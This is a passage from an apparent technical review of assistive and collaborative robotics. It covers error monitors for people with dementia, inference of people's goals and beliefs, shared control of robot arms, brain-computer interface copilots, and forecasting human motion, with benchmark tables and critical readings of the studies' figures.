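| Tool substitution | using a fork in place of a spoon | 0 |
| Action addition | putting an unrelated item on the plate | 11 |
| Capture | slicing something unrelated to the task | 13 |
| Spatial misreach | opening an irrelevant cupboard and leaving with nothing | 83 |

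Some types had only nine test episodes, but the pattern is plausible. Opening an irrelevant cupboard looks odd in almost any task, whereas putting jam on toast is a mistake only if the toast was supposed to have butter. The monitor can't confirm an omission, such as not stirring the coffee, until the person declares the task finished, because she might still do it later. By then it may be too late to help.

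Wang and colleagues also tried a program that knew the general goal of the task and raised an alarm whenever an action lengthened the remaining plan. It raised false alarms in 62 per cent of the error-free episodes, because most correct ways to make breakfast are not the shortest.

The language models and human annotators worked on 60 episodes. These figures leave out errors that became visible only at the end.

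| Monitor | Alarm at the right step (per cent) | Missed errors (per cent) | False alarms in error-free episodes (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 73 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 31 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 46 | 23 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42 | 27 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 8 | 77 |
| Trained monitor | 23 | 73 | 7 |

With so few episodes, the ranking of the language models is unreliable, and all three American companies have since released newer models. False alarms are a problem for every model in the table, and they would matter more at home than in the test, where half of the episodes contained errors. If a person makes such an error in 10 of every 100 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give about 5 timely alarms and interrupt 27 tasks in which nothing was wrong. The human annotators would give about 7 timely alarms and interrupt 15 such tasks. Wang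 and colleagues warn that false alarms erode a person's autonomy and trust, while a missed error could mean a stove left on. They suggest that users and carers set the alarm threshold.

The errors are synthetic. Two clinical experts reviewed 24 episodes together without seeing the labels and found 10 of the 12 injected errors plausible, but nobody has tested the monitors on recordings of patients.

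### A wrong belief about an apple

People also go wrong because something changed while they were out of the room. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David puts it in the fridge. Alice comes back and walks around looking for it. A helper that saw all this should realise that she wants the apple and thinks it is on the table, and then fetch it from the fridge.

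MindPower has 390 scenarios of this kind and 200 in which the helper must infer an unstated goal, for example when a wheelchair user's way is blocked. A model watches a video and writes a description of what happened, its own beliefs and the beliefs it attributes to the person. It then writes its own desire and intention, a decision, and a list of actions.

GPT-4o listed only 2.9 per cent of the actions in the reference answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 2.5 per cent, and a small model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the task listed 15.4 per cent. Nine people who took the same test managed only 26.3 per cent, so the models' scores are less poor than they look. The test scores answers by how well they match one particular list of actions, but there are many ways to help Alice. The small model was also trained on answers by the annotators who wrote the reference answers, so part of its lead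 may come from learning how they wrote.

On a looser measure, which compares the meaning of the decision with the reference, people scored 57 out of 100, the trained model 47 and GPT-4o 34. The models often missed details of what the person was doing and based their answers on the surroundings instead. When a man in a wheelchair was trying to reach a distant cup, GPT-4o inferred that he wanted to open the refrigerator.

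The reference answer for the apple is to walk to the fridge, open it, take out the apple and walk to Alice. A helper that told her "It's in the fridge" would match none of these steps, even though this would correct her belief and let her get the apple herself, which she may well prefer.

### When help takes work away

Cao and colleagues object to helpers that take over, because people can lose practice, self-esteem and the sense that they can manage. The worry is reasonable, particularly for someone recovering from an injury, for whom opening a cupboard may be part of the recovery. But the 30-point penalty in Smart Help is the designers' estimate of how much unneeded help bothers people, and no real person rated the help.

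The penalty also fails to distinguish being able to do something from wanting to do it. Someone with painful hands may be able to open a jar and still be glad if the robot does it. Wanting to do something without being able to is just as common, for example when a four-year-old refuses help with a zip. A helper therefore needs to estimate what the person would like to do herself, and the simplest way is to ask her.

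CHAIC gives some indirect evidence about how much work different helpers leave to a person. In the task with obstacles, a wheelchair user and a helper that followed hand-written rules together delivered 44 per cent of the objects, almost the same as the 42 per cent delivered with a GPT-4 helper. But the rule-based helper made about 19 per cent of the deliveries, while the GPT-4 helper made about 45 per cent. The wheelchair user therefore personally delivered roughly 36 per cent of the objects with the rule-based helper and 23 per cent with the GPT-4 helper, compared with 7 per cent alone. Du and colleagues observe that the GPT-4 helper often carried objects itself when it should have cleared the way.

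Rehabilitation engineers have a general answer to this problem, called assist-as-needed control. A robot that guides a patient's arm gives only as much force as the patient lacks, and keeps testing whether it could give less. A simple version updates the force after every attempt:

next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

The error is how far the arm strayed from its path, and g sets how strongly the robot responds to it. The factor f is slightly below 1, so the robot gradually withdraws its help unless the patient keeps making errors. With f at 0.8, a force of 10 newtons falls to about 1 after ten accurate attempts. If f were 1, the robot would go on pushing with 10 newtons after the patient had recovered, and she would have little reason to try harder. The drawback is that a patient who needs the 10 newtons will keep getting them only if she keeps making small errors.

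Opening a microwave door for someone is all or nothing, but a household helper can still offer less help by waiting a little longer, then giving a hint, and stepping in only if the hint fails. Some systems for people with dementia already use hints. COACH, which Wang and colleagues cite, watches a person wash her hands and prompts her through the steps. A helper could also withdraw its help when the person starts to succeed, much as the arm robot does. Smart Help doesn't do this over the longer term, because each person's abilities stay fixed for the whole task and the next task brings a new person.

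None of these four projects measured whether needless help makes people less independent, or whether holding back prevents it. Simulated people don't get weaker from lack of practice. A proper test would give real people different helpers for several weeks, then measure what each person could still do alone.

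## Shared control: robot arms that guess what the user is reaching for

Someone who cannot use their arms may still be able to steer a robot arm. To pick up a cup, the arm has to move its hand to the right place, turn it to a suitable angle and close the fingers. A joystick controls only a few of these movements at a time, and steering with brain signals is even harder. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, note that such interfaces make steering tedious and many goals impossible to achieve.

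In shared control, the robot guesses which object the user is reaching for and supplies part of the motion. The household helpers had their own bodies, but here the user and the robot move the same arm. If the robot guesses wrong, it pulls the arm off the user's course, though the user can see the error at once and steer against it.

### Mixing two commands

The simplest way to share an arm is to take a weighted average of the two commands. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, call this policy blending:

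robot's motion = (1 − α) × U + α × P

The robot's hand moves at velocity (1 − α)U + αP, where U is the motion the user commands, P is the motion the robot predicts she wants, and α is the robot's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose two cups stand 30 cm apart and the hand is 20 cm back from the point midway between them, so each cup is 25 cm away. The user pushes the joystick straight ahead at 10 cm per second. The robot predicts that she wants the left cup, so P is directed towards that cup at the same speed. With α at 0.5, the hand moves forward at 9 cm per second and left at 3 cm per second.

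The robot needs a prediction before it can propose anything. It could pick the object nearest to the hand, but the path so far is better evidence:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

The detour is how much going through the hand's present position adds to the best path from the start to the goal. If the detour is 3 units for a glass but only 0.5 for a bowl, and the two were equally likely beforehand, the bowl is now about 12 times as likely, even if the glass is nearer. The method has trouble when one object stands directly behind another, because a slight swerve makes the farther one look more likely.

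Finally, α should depend on how confident the robot is. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment measured confidence as max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. With D at 25 cm, the robot in the example would give no help at the start, and its confidence would reach 0.6 when the hand was 10 cm from the left cup.

Eight students used the system to grasp objects, steering the robot's arm by moving their own while a camera tracked their bodies. A timid version increased α, the robot's share of control, as the robot became more confident in its prediction, but never took over completely. An aggressive version took over as soon as confidence passed a threshold. Each student tried both versions on easy and hard tasks, with the robot's prediction sometimes right and sometimes wrong. To produce wrong predictions, Dragan and Srinivasa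 had the robot predict the nearest object and asked the student to grasp the farther one.

The average task took about 28 seconds. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds and hard tasks added 22.9. The aggressive version took 19.4 seconds longer overall than the timid one, but the robot guessed wrong in half of the trials, far more often than anyone would accept in practice. Dragan and Srinivasa calculate that aggressive help would be faster overall if the robot guessed wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of cases.

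These figures imply that aggressive help saved about 9 seconds when the prediction was right and lost about 48 when it was wrong. A wrong guess therefore did about five times as much harm as a right one did good, compared with three times in the supper example, so the robot needs to be right about 84 per cent of the time rather than 75. The threshold is uncertain because the study had eight participants. *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that the robot's share of control should also depend on its confidence in the user, and even on who the user is.

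### Helping before the target is known

Policy blending helps the user reach one object, so it provides little help while two are equally likely. Hindsight optimization, which Javdani and colleagues apply to shared control, considers all the possible goals at once. The robot picks the motion with the lowest average cost over the goals, weighted by their probabilities. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the user's commands. Fern and colleagues used the same shortcut for the hidden-goal decision problem, with values in place of costs.

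In the two-cup example, we treat the remaining distance as the cost and ignore that penalty. The table shows how many centimetres a 5 cm movement saves.

| Movement | If she wants the left cup | If she wants the right cup | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Towards the left cup | 5.0 | 0.9 | 3.0 |

When both cups are equally likely to be the one she wants, the robot's best choice is to move straight ahead. If she nudges the joystick left and the probability of the left cup rises to 0.75, the best direction turns about 21 degrees to the left, while the cup lies 37 degrees to the left. The robot can help less in this way as the hand draws level with the cups. Midway between them, every centimetre towards one is a centimetre away from the other, so the robot can do nothing useful until one becomes more likely.

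Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with policy blending. Ten people who had experience in robotics, but not with this system, used two joysticks to steer an arm and grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. The joysticks controlled the hand's position and a button closed the hand. The robot turned the hand to fit an object once that object became much more likely than the others to be the target. Each participant grasped each object once with each method. With hindsight optimization, they were significantly faster (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021).

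Part of hindsight optimization's advantage came from helping from the start of each reach. The blending method used the distance-based measure of confidence, so it gave no help until the hand was close. Blending with a better measure might have narrowed the gap, so the result is clearer evidence for helping early than for choosing hindsight optimization over blending.

### When the robot goes for the wrong object

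Suppose the robot is heading for the left cup and the user wants the right one. She steers towards the right cup at 10 cm per second, and the robot proposes the same speed towards the left one. With α at 0.5, the sideways movements cancel out and the hand goes straight between the cups. With α at 0.75, the hand drifts towards the left cup however firmly she steers to the right, and she needs α to fall to get control back.

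In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiment, when the aggressive robot set off towards the wrong object, the students quickly moved against it, its confidence dropped, and it followed them again. They could do this because the robot inferred the target from the position of the students' arms, which they could move freely even while the robot had full control of its own movement.

The user and the robot both control the same arm, so its position partly reflects the robot's own assistance. If the robot inferred the target from the position of its hand, moving towards the wrong cup would make it more confident that the user wanted that cup. Javdani and colleagues avoid this feedback loop by using only the user's joystick commands as evidence of the goal, much as CLIPS excludes its helper's own actions.

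*Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested whether people could overcome help that was consistently wrong. Passers-by in a public place were invited to pick up a cup with a robot whose "assistance" steered away from it. Participants still picked up the cup by learning how the arm pulled and correcting for it. This suggests that users can adapt to a robot that is consistently wrong, but a robot that changes its guess from moment to moment gives them less chance to learn the correction.

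Users' ability to adapt also makes their goals harder to infer. Most of these systems assume that people steer as they would without help. But a user who has learned that the arm drifts left may push further right to compensate, and the robot may then infer that she wants something further to the right. Aronson and Short found that help changed how people steered in a computer game, in which 24 people, mostly students, popped moving bubbles with a fast, hard-to-steer ball. They planned detailed paths when steering alone, such as moving along diagonals, but when the computer contributed half of the motion, many just aimed at clusters of bubbles and left the details to it.

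The user's goal may be missing from the robot's list. For example, she might reach for a napkin when the list contains only two cups. If her movement has a likelihood of 0.01 for the left cup and 0.001 for the right one, equal priors give the left cup a probability of 0.91. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) therefore bases the robot's share of control on how well the user's movements fit the most likely goal, rather than on how far that goal is ahead of the others. It measures this fit by estimating β, the rationality parameter. If even the best goal on the list fits badly, the user keeps control.

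In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a person corrects a robot while it acts, and gets more control when her commands diverge from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when she pushes harder. The method sets her share of control separately for horizontal movement, height and rotation, so she can correct the height of the robot's hand without having to control its angle. Her share changes gradually, which gives her time to react.

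A robot arm at a table can usually stop while its user corrects a wrong guess, but a powered leg can't stop in the middle of a stride.

### Steering with brain signals

A user who can't move a joystick can sometimes steer with a brain–computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Lee and colleagues added shared control to an interface that reads electrical activity through the scalp. The interface requires no surgery, but its signals are noisy. The team built two AI "copilots", one for moving a cursor to targets and one for picking up blocks with a robot arm.

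With the cursor copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets at 3.9 times the previous rate, according to the study's abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces. The participant also used the arm to move randomly chosen blocks to randomly chosen places, which they could not do without the copilot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a participant moving four blocks in the arm task.

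If the blocks always went to the same places, a copilot that knew where the blocks were could complete the task without any information from the user's brain. Because the blocks and destinations were chosen at random, the brain signals had to convey at least which block and which place the user meant. The copilot could then handle the details of the movement, which are hard to decode from signals recorded at the scalp.

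These results come from one participant with paralysis, so they show that the approach can work but not how often it will. The 3.9-fold improvement is a ratio, and would look less impressive if the participant hit very few targets without help. The arm result matters more, because the participant became able to do something new.

### Vision-language models that infer the task

Earlier systems chose from a preset list of objects. Recent ones use vision-language models, which process images and text together, to work out what a user is trying to do in an unfamiliar scene. *Casper* (2025) presents a mobile robot whose model interprets snippets of the user's steering and selects from a library of skills. In tests with people, the system improved performance, reduced mental effort and satisfied users more, compared with direct steering and earlier kinds of assistance.

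The model in *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026) works without a library of skills. It uses camera images from four recent moments and a list of completed steps to describe in words both the current action and the goal it serves, which the robot has to know before it can continue alone.

They trained the model on robot recordings and used a language model that compares sentences to score its descriptions against reference descriptions. A score of 1 means the language model rated the two as having the same meaning.

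| Model | Current action | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.563 | 0.470 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.581 | 0.554 |
| Jia and colleagues' model before training | 0.581 | 0.564 |
| After training | 0.825 | 0.821 |
| After training, with images only from the start of the action | 0.793 | 0.792 |

The last row shows that the trained model did nearly as well without seeing the movement it was supposed to interpret. Most of its success must come from the scene and the earlier steps, which show what someone would normally do there. In terms of Bayes' rule, the model has a strong prior, and the person's movements improve its guesses only modestly. That works well for an egg next to an egg tray, but if a user wants to put the egg somewhere unusual, the model may keep suggesting the tray.

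The trained model also scored higher partly because it had learned the style of the action descriptions, which the untrained models had no chance to do. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote these descriptions and grouped them into goals, and people checked only about half of the recordings. On test actions whose descriptions had not appeared in training, the trained model's scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717, still well above those of the other models.

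Jia and colleagues then tried the model on a real robot arm, which an operator steered with a motion-tracking glove. After the model inferred the goal, the operator checked it and, if it was correct, handed control to a second model that completed the task. In five tasks with five trials each, operators steered for 34.6 per cent less time than with GPT-4o and 39.8 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Luna. The trained model took about 0.7 seconds per inference, while the others took roughly 2 to 3.5 seconds, by which time a reach for an apple may be nearly over.

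When the robot checks the goal with the user before moving, a wrong inference usually leads to a rejected suggestion rather than a wrong movement. The check is also necessary here because the model doesn't produce a reliable confidence estimate, which leaves the robot no good basis for setting α. But confirming a goal is easier for someone wearing a glove than for someone using a brain–computer interface, who would have to confirm each goal through the same noisy signals used to control the arm. Steering less also didn't always save time, because the robot moved more slowly than a skilled operator.

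In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the user says what she wants, and a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into motor commands, moves the hand to the object. When the hand is about to touch something, the system asks her to step in, because such models tend to fail at contact. Policy blending with distance-based confidence instead gives the robot more control as the hand approaches the object. A robot can evidently identify the object the user wants without being able to grasp it, so α should reflect both abilities. Song and colleagues report that Assistron succeeds more often than the robot alone and takes less effort than ordinary steering. But users who can't make fine movements may need the robot's help in the last few centimetres.

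How to share control with these newer models is still an open question. *SAPS* (2026) compares switching control over completely, mixing the two commands equally, and mixing them in proportions that depend on how closely they agree.

### Speed and the sense of control

Javdani and colleagues expected participants to prefer hindsight optimization because it was faster and took less effort. Participants recognised that it was faster but leaned towards policy blending. When rating how much they would like to use each method on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave blending an average of 4.9 and hindsight optimization 4.1. When they chose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimization), the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people dislike the faster method, but it also doesn't support the idea that saving time is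 enough to make people prefer a method.

One participant got faster with practice but still disliked the feeling that the arm had a mind of its own. That reaction is understandable when a machine starts moving before its user has touched the joystick, even in a useful direction. Participants reported feeling less in control with hindsight optimization, but the difference was smaller when they rated whether the robot did what they wanted.

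Their movements help to explain the split. Some people who preferred hindsight optimization let the robot do most of the moving and nudged it only to indicate the right object. People who preferred blending often steered against the robot. Javdani and colleagues calculated what the robot would have done for one such participant had it known the goal. The participant would still have opposed it at times, so the mismatch was about the path to the object as well as which object it was. Better goal inference wouldn't correct the path, because the robot would have to learn how each user likes to move. *Adaptor* (2026) partly addresses this by inferring intentions across operators whose skill and steering vary.

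People can also feel in control when they are not. Some students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study followed the aggressive robot's movements without realising that it had taken over, because it was doing what they had intended. Others preferred the timid version on easy tasks, even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. On hard tasks where the prediction was correct, some strongly preferred the aggressive version and said they appreciated its precision. So users' sense of control seems to depend both on how much of the motion they supply and on whether the arm does what they expect.

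Task difficulty may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. Dragan and Srinivasa cite Erkang You and Kris Hauser, whose users preferred a fully autonomous mode for a complicated simulated task, and Kim and colleagues, whose users preferred manual control for tasks such as grasping. Autonomy was much faster than manual control in the first study and about as fast in the second. Kim and colleagues' participants had spinal cord injuries, although one might expect people with disabilities to care more about finishing the task than about steering the arm themselves.

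## Forecasting a co-worker's movements

A user steering a robot arm can see a wrong guess at once and push against it. A robot working beside someone moves its own arm, so the first sign of a wrong guess may be that both reach for the same spot. Suppose a woman is assembling a shelf across a workbench from a robot. If she reaches across at one metre per second, her hand moves 50 cm in half a second. If the robot plans around where her hand is now, her hand will have moved by the time the robot's arm arrives.

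The robot therefore needs to forecast her motion over the next second or so and predict her next action, which may be several seconds away. If it predicts that she will want screws once the bracket is in place, it can fetch them while she is still holding the bracket.

### What a forecast is made from

The main input is a sequence of poses. Each pose lists the 3D positions of the person's joints, such as wrists, elbows and knees, or the angles at which the joints are bent. Gaze is also useful evidence, because people usually look at an object before they reach for it, and so are the objects on the bench, because they limit what the person can reach for. The order of the steps in the task matters most for predicting the next action. Suppose the instructions make it 80 per cent likely that the woman will pick up the bracket next and 20 per cent likely that she will pick up the drill. If her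 hand then moves in a direction that is four times as likely when she is reaching for the drill as when she is reaching for the bracket, the two become equally likely.

The simplest way to forecast a co-worker's movement is physical extrapolation, which assumes that her hand will keep its present speed and direction. This works for about a tenth of a second because an arm has momentum, but it fails when she slows down to grasp something. Inverse planning can forecast further ahead by inferring which object she is heading for and predicting a path to it.

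Neural networks learn to forecast movement from recordings of people moving. A recurrent network reads the poses one at a time and keeps a running summary. It predicts the next pose, then uses that prediction to predict the one after, so early errors carry over into later poses. A graph network represents the joints as linked points, which lets it use the elbow's movement to predict the wrist's. A transformer relates all moments and joints to one another directly.

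These networks usually produce a single forecast, although a person mid-movement could often do several things next. A diffusion model can output several futures. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the person's movement so far, and different starting noise leads to a different future. The steps take time, which is a problem for a robot that has to react quickly. *HumanCM* (2025) lists diffusion models that need 10 to 100 steps per forecast and presents a related kind of model that needs one.

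*SGIP* (2026) predicts several futures in a different way, and it uses the person's surroundings as well as her movement. It assigns probabilities to a set of learned codes for how someone might interact with the scene, then predicts one future for each of the most likely codes. When both models made three forecasts from the same inputs, it had smaller errors than an adapted diffusion model. It also ranks its futures, so a robot that can prepare for only one can use the top-ranked one.

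### The forecast that nobody moves

The usual measure of accuracy is mean per-joint position error, the average distance between each joint's forecast position and its actual position. Suppose a forecast puts the woman's wrist at (400, 200, 900), in millimetres, and the wrist ends up at (430, 240, 900). The error is √(30² + 40²) = 50 mm. If the elbow is off by 20 mm and the shoulder by 5 mm, the mean error for the three joints is 25 mm.

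An error of 25 mm is hard to judge without a comparison. *On human motion prediction using recurrent neural networks* (Martinez, Black and Romero, 2017) compares the leading networks of the time with a forecast that simply repeats the person's last pose. The comparison uses Human3.6M, a large collection of motion recordings in which seven actors perform 15 activities. The errors in the table are differences in joint angles, not distances in millimetres.

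| Forecast | Walking, 80 ms ahead | Walking, 400 ms | Smoking, 80 ms | Smoking, 400 ms | Discussion, 80 ms | Discussion, 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERD, a network from 2015 | 0.93 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 2.42 | 2.27 | 2.76 |
| SRNN, a network from 2016 | 0.81 | 1.30 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 1.22 | 1.93 |
| Repeat the last pose | 0.39 | 1.15 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.04 |
| Martinez and colleagues' network | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 0.31 | 1.09 |

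Even for walking, the older networks were less accurate than a forecast that the person would stay still. Their first predicted pose jumped unrealistically from the last observed pose. Martinez and colleagues attribute this partly to the noise that designers had added to the training data. The noise helped the networks produce plausible movement over several seconds but made the first few frames less accurate.

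Their own network predicts the change from one pose to the next, so its forecast starts from the person's current pose. They trained it on all 15 activities together, and on its own predictions so that it learned to recover from its errors. It clearly beat the frozen pose on walking, but did worse on smoking and no better on discussion. The test used only eight sequences per activity, all from one actor, so the small differences are unreliable. The gap between the older networks and the frozen pose is much too large to be explained by the small test.

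Networks have since improved on the frozen pose, but more for some movements than others. *PVRED* (2019) reports an error of 0.47 for predicting walking 560 milliseconds ahead, compared with 1.10 for the frozen pose. For jumping one second ahead, its error was 1.75, compared with 1.77 for the frozen pose. Walking repeats every second or so, and a network can learn the cycle, whereas a jump depends more on what the person decides to do.

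### Scoring several futures

Recent forecasters look further ahead. *Gaussian-Mixture Latent Flow for Stochastic 3D Human Motion Prediction* (2026), for example, observes half a second of movement and predicts the next two seconds. Over that time the woman at the bench could pick up the drill, step back or answer somebody's question, so researchers let the model make many forecasts and score the best one. *KHMP* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

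average displacement error = minimum over forecasts k of (1/T) Σ ‖Y_t − Ŷ_k,t‖

final displacement error = minimum over forecasts k of ‖Y_T − Ŷ_k,T‖

Y_t is the person's true pose at time t, Ŷ_k,t is the pose in forecast k, and T is the last moment. Each formula takes its own minimum, so the average error and the final error can come from different forecasts. *SGIP* also reports the final error of the forecast with the lowest average error, so that both errors come from the same forecast.

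Scoring only the best of several forecasts rewards a model for covering the possibilities, but a robot doesn't know which forecast will turn out best. Suppose the woman's hand is equally likely to come down anywhere along a 60 cm stretch of bench. A single forecast in the middle is off by 15 cm on average. Six forecasts spaced 10 cm apart have a best error of only 2.5 cm on average, although they contain no more information about where the hand will go.

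*FlowMoP* (2026), which forecasts several people at once, reports the lowest errors so far on two standard datasets. On one of them, it reduced the error in posture by 12.2 per cent and the final displacement error by 7.2 per cent, compared with the best model that gives a single forecast. But the scores count only the best of six forecasts, so some of the improvement may come from having six tries. The model also estimates how likely each future is, which is more useful to a robot than the lower errors. A planner can then avoid the places where the co-worker's hand is likely to be, instead of treating all possible futures as equally probable.

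Some researchers also measure how much a model's forecasts differ from one another, which detects models that repeat the same forecast 50 times. A model can score well on this measure by predicting absurd movements, so the diversity score is informative only alongside accuracy and some check that the movements look human.

### The movement that matters

Even a correctly computed average error can rank forecasters in the wrong order for someone who works next to a robot. Suppose one forecaster is off by 10 mm at 16 of a woman's joints but by 300 mm at her right wrist, because she reaches suddenly for a falling screw. Its mean error over the 17 joints is 27 mm. A second forecaster is off by 30 mm at every joint, so its mean error is higher. But if the robot's arm is passing the bench, the second forecast is better, because the wrist is the only joint that matters.

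Averaging over occasions has the same effect. A forecaster that is off by 20 mm in 99 reaches and by 600 mm in the hundredth has an average error of 25.8 mm. It therefore scores better than one that is always off by 30 mm, even though its 600 mm error may lead to a collision.

Training can make the problem worse. Suppose the woman's hand is equally likely to end up 30 cm to the left or 30 cm to the right. A network that minimises the average squared error will predict the middle, because the squared error there is always 900, while picking a side gives 0 half the time and 3,600 the other half, an average of 1,800. The forecast then puts the hand where it will not end up and marks both possible destinations as free. Martinez and colleagues noticed a similar effect in their network, whose longer forecasts settled into an average pose. The forecasts with the lowest errors were not the ones that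 looked most like human movement.

The recordings also contain few sudden reactions. According to *Long-Term Prediction of Local and Global Human Motion with Occlusion Recovery* (2026), the activities in Human3.6M include greeting, posing, waiting and walking a dog. AMASS, an archive that combines 24 collections, ranges from daily movements to dancing. Training on these gives a network few examples of people snatching a hand back from a hot motor. *Long-Term Prediction* also tests its method on HA4M, a set of recordings of manufacturing work, which is closer to what a robot at a workbench would observe.

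A better test for a robot that works beside a person would count how often the forecast was off by more than the distance between the person and the robot's arm. Designers also have the robot keep a safe distance that doesn't depend on the forecast being right.

### What a team gains

A forecast's accuracy matters only if it improves the work. In *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, Lasota and Shah (2015) had people share a task with a robot that adapted its movements to theirs and with one that always took the shortest path.

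| Measure | Change with the adaptive robot (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Time to finish the task | 5.57 faster |
| Time when both were moving | 19.9 more |
| Time the person spent idle | 2.96 less |
| Time the robot spent idle | 17.3 less |
| Distance between person and robot | 15.1 greater |

The team was faster with the adaptive robot, even though keeping further away means taking longer routes. This is probably because the person and the robot got in each other's way less. The time saving was modest, roughly three seconds in a minute, and most of the reduction in waiting was the robot's. Participants also felt safer and more comfortable with the adaptive robot, which may matter more to them than the time saved. The study compared two complete ways of planning movement, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from good forecasts and how much from keeping out of the way in general.

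Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, isolated the value of knowing where a partner is going. In their online study, 196 participants each directed a cartoon figure that shared a set of tasks with a virtual robot. Either the figure or the robot could do some tasks alone, but other tasks required both to be present. When a participant clicked on a task, the figure travelled to it.

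Every participant worked with a fixed robot, which kept to its original plan unless that became impossible, and a reactive robot, which replanned whenever the person reached a task. Half of the participants also worked with a robot that received their choice as soon as they clicked. The other half worked with one that used the Boltzmann model to infer the choice from the figure's movement, and replanned as it went. Liu and colleagues made the figure travel along a curve so that the inference would sometimes be wrong, and it was wrong 27 per cent of the time.

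| Robot | Time saved compared with reactive robot (seconds) | Rating compared with reactive robot (7-point scale) | Person and robot went for the same task (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | −0.52 | −0.72 | 18.1 |
| Reactive | 0 | 0 | 14.6 |
| Inferred the goal | 0.47 | 0.91 | 8.6 |
| Knew the goal | 0.69 | 1.44 | 1.5 |

The robot that inferred the goal achieved most of the benefit of the one that knew it. Wrong guesses did less harm here than with Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive robot arm, which had to be right about 84 per cent of the time to be worth having. A wrong guess pulled that arm off the user's course, whereas here it sent the robot towards another task that somebody had to do anyway, and the robot could turn round a moment later. The robot was also wrong in 27 per cent of moments, not 27 per cent of journeys, so it could be wrong for the first quarter of a journey and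 still end up in the right place.

The gains may be smaller at a real workbench. Liu and colleagues chose layouts in which the robots would make noticeably different choices, but in many real tasks their choices would be similar. Participants also had no control over how their figure moved, so they couldn't hesitate or swerve. And where a factory has already fixed the order of work, the robot has little to infer. Liu and colleagues note that people in such settings prefer a robot that takes the lead and gives instructions.

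### Plans that involve a body

Liu and colleagues' robot treated its partner as a point moving across a flat surface. That is enough to predict which table someone is walking to, but not what she will do there. For example, a worker holding a shelf in both hands can't pick up a drill until she puts the shelf down, even if the drill is the nearest object.

*A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) describes GenEA (Generative Embodied Agent), a model that includes the body. GenEA represents a plan at three levels. The first is a series of actions, such as picking up a block or jumping to a platform. The second turns each action into a path for the hands or feet, with some random error because people move imprecisely. The third simulates gravity and the forces between objects. If someone pulls a block out from under two others, GenEA predicts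 that those two will fall, and a clever plan may use the fall to put them in place.

A plan's probability depends on its cost:

P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−κ × cost)

This is the Boltzmann model applied to whole plans for a body instead of single steps. A plan is less probable when its movements have more total kinetic energy, and κ plays the same role as β. GenEA then infers goals by inverse planning.

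Shah and colleagues compared GenEA's answers with those of 60 people in each of three experiments. In the first, people watched somebody move a block and judged which of two structures the person was building, or saw the structure and judged which move had come first. GenEA's answers correlated with theirs at 0.88. The correlation was 0.93 for judgments of whether somebody would use one hand or two, and 0.91 for judgments of how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms. People rated wooden platforms as harder to cross than stone ones, presumably because wooden platforms are lighter and topple more easily. GenEA reproduced this difference, but a version without the physics did not.

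GenEA also came closer to human judgements than ChatGPT 5.0, which OpenAI has since replaced. The experiments show that GenEA judges plans as people do, which is different from predicting how people move. Participants looked at pictures of blocks and platforms, usually with two answers to choose from, and GenEA received the exact position of every object. A robot would first have to find the objects with its cameras and then compare many more plans in time to act. Shah and colleagues suggest adding a perception system. If that works, a robot could predict that the woman will put the shelf down before she reaches for the drill, without learning this from recordings of people with shelves.

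### When the person reacts to the robot

All these methods face the difficulty that a co-worker is also watching the robot. Suppose the woman reaches straight across the bench nine times out of ten when she works alone. If a robot arm is moving over the bench, she may wait for it or go round it. A forecaster trained on people working alone still predicts that she will reach straight across, so the robot stops to let her through. If she is waiting for the robot, neither of them moves.

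In the household simulations, NOPA's network avoided a similar problem by ignoring the sequence of changes in the apartment. Motion forecasters can't do this, because the sequence of movements is their main evidence.

Recordings of several people together help only partly. *SimpliHuMoN* (2026) uses two such datasets. One shows pairs of people moving through a real environment, and the other contains synthesised interactions between three people, who may not have been reacting to each other at all. People also probably make way for each other differently than they do for a machine.

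One remedy is to forecast the person's movement separately for each action the robot might take, and then choose an action by considering how it would affect her. This requires recordings of people with robots, which become less reliable whenever somebody changes how the robot behaves. Another risk is that if the data show that people usually step aside, the robot will learn to keep going. Its forecasts would then be accurate only because it forced people to step aside.

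### Making the robot easy to read

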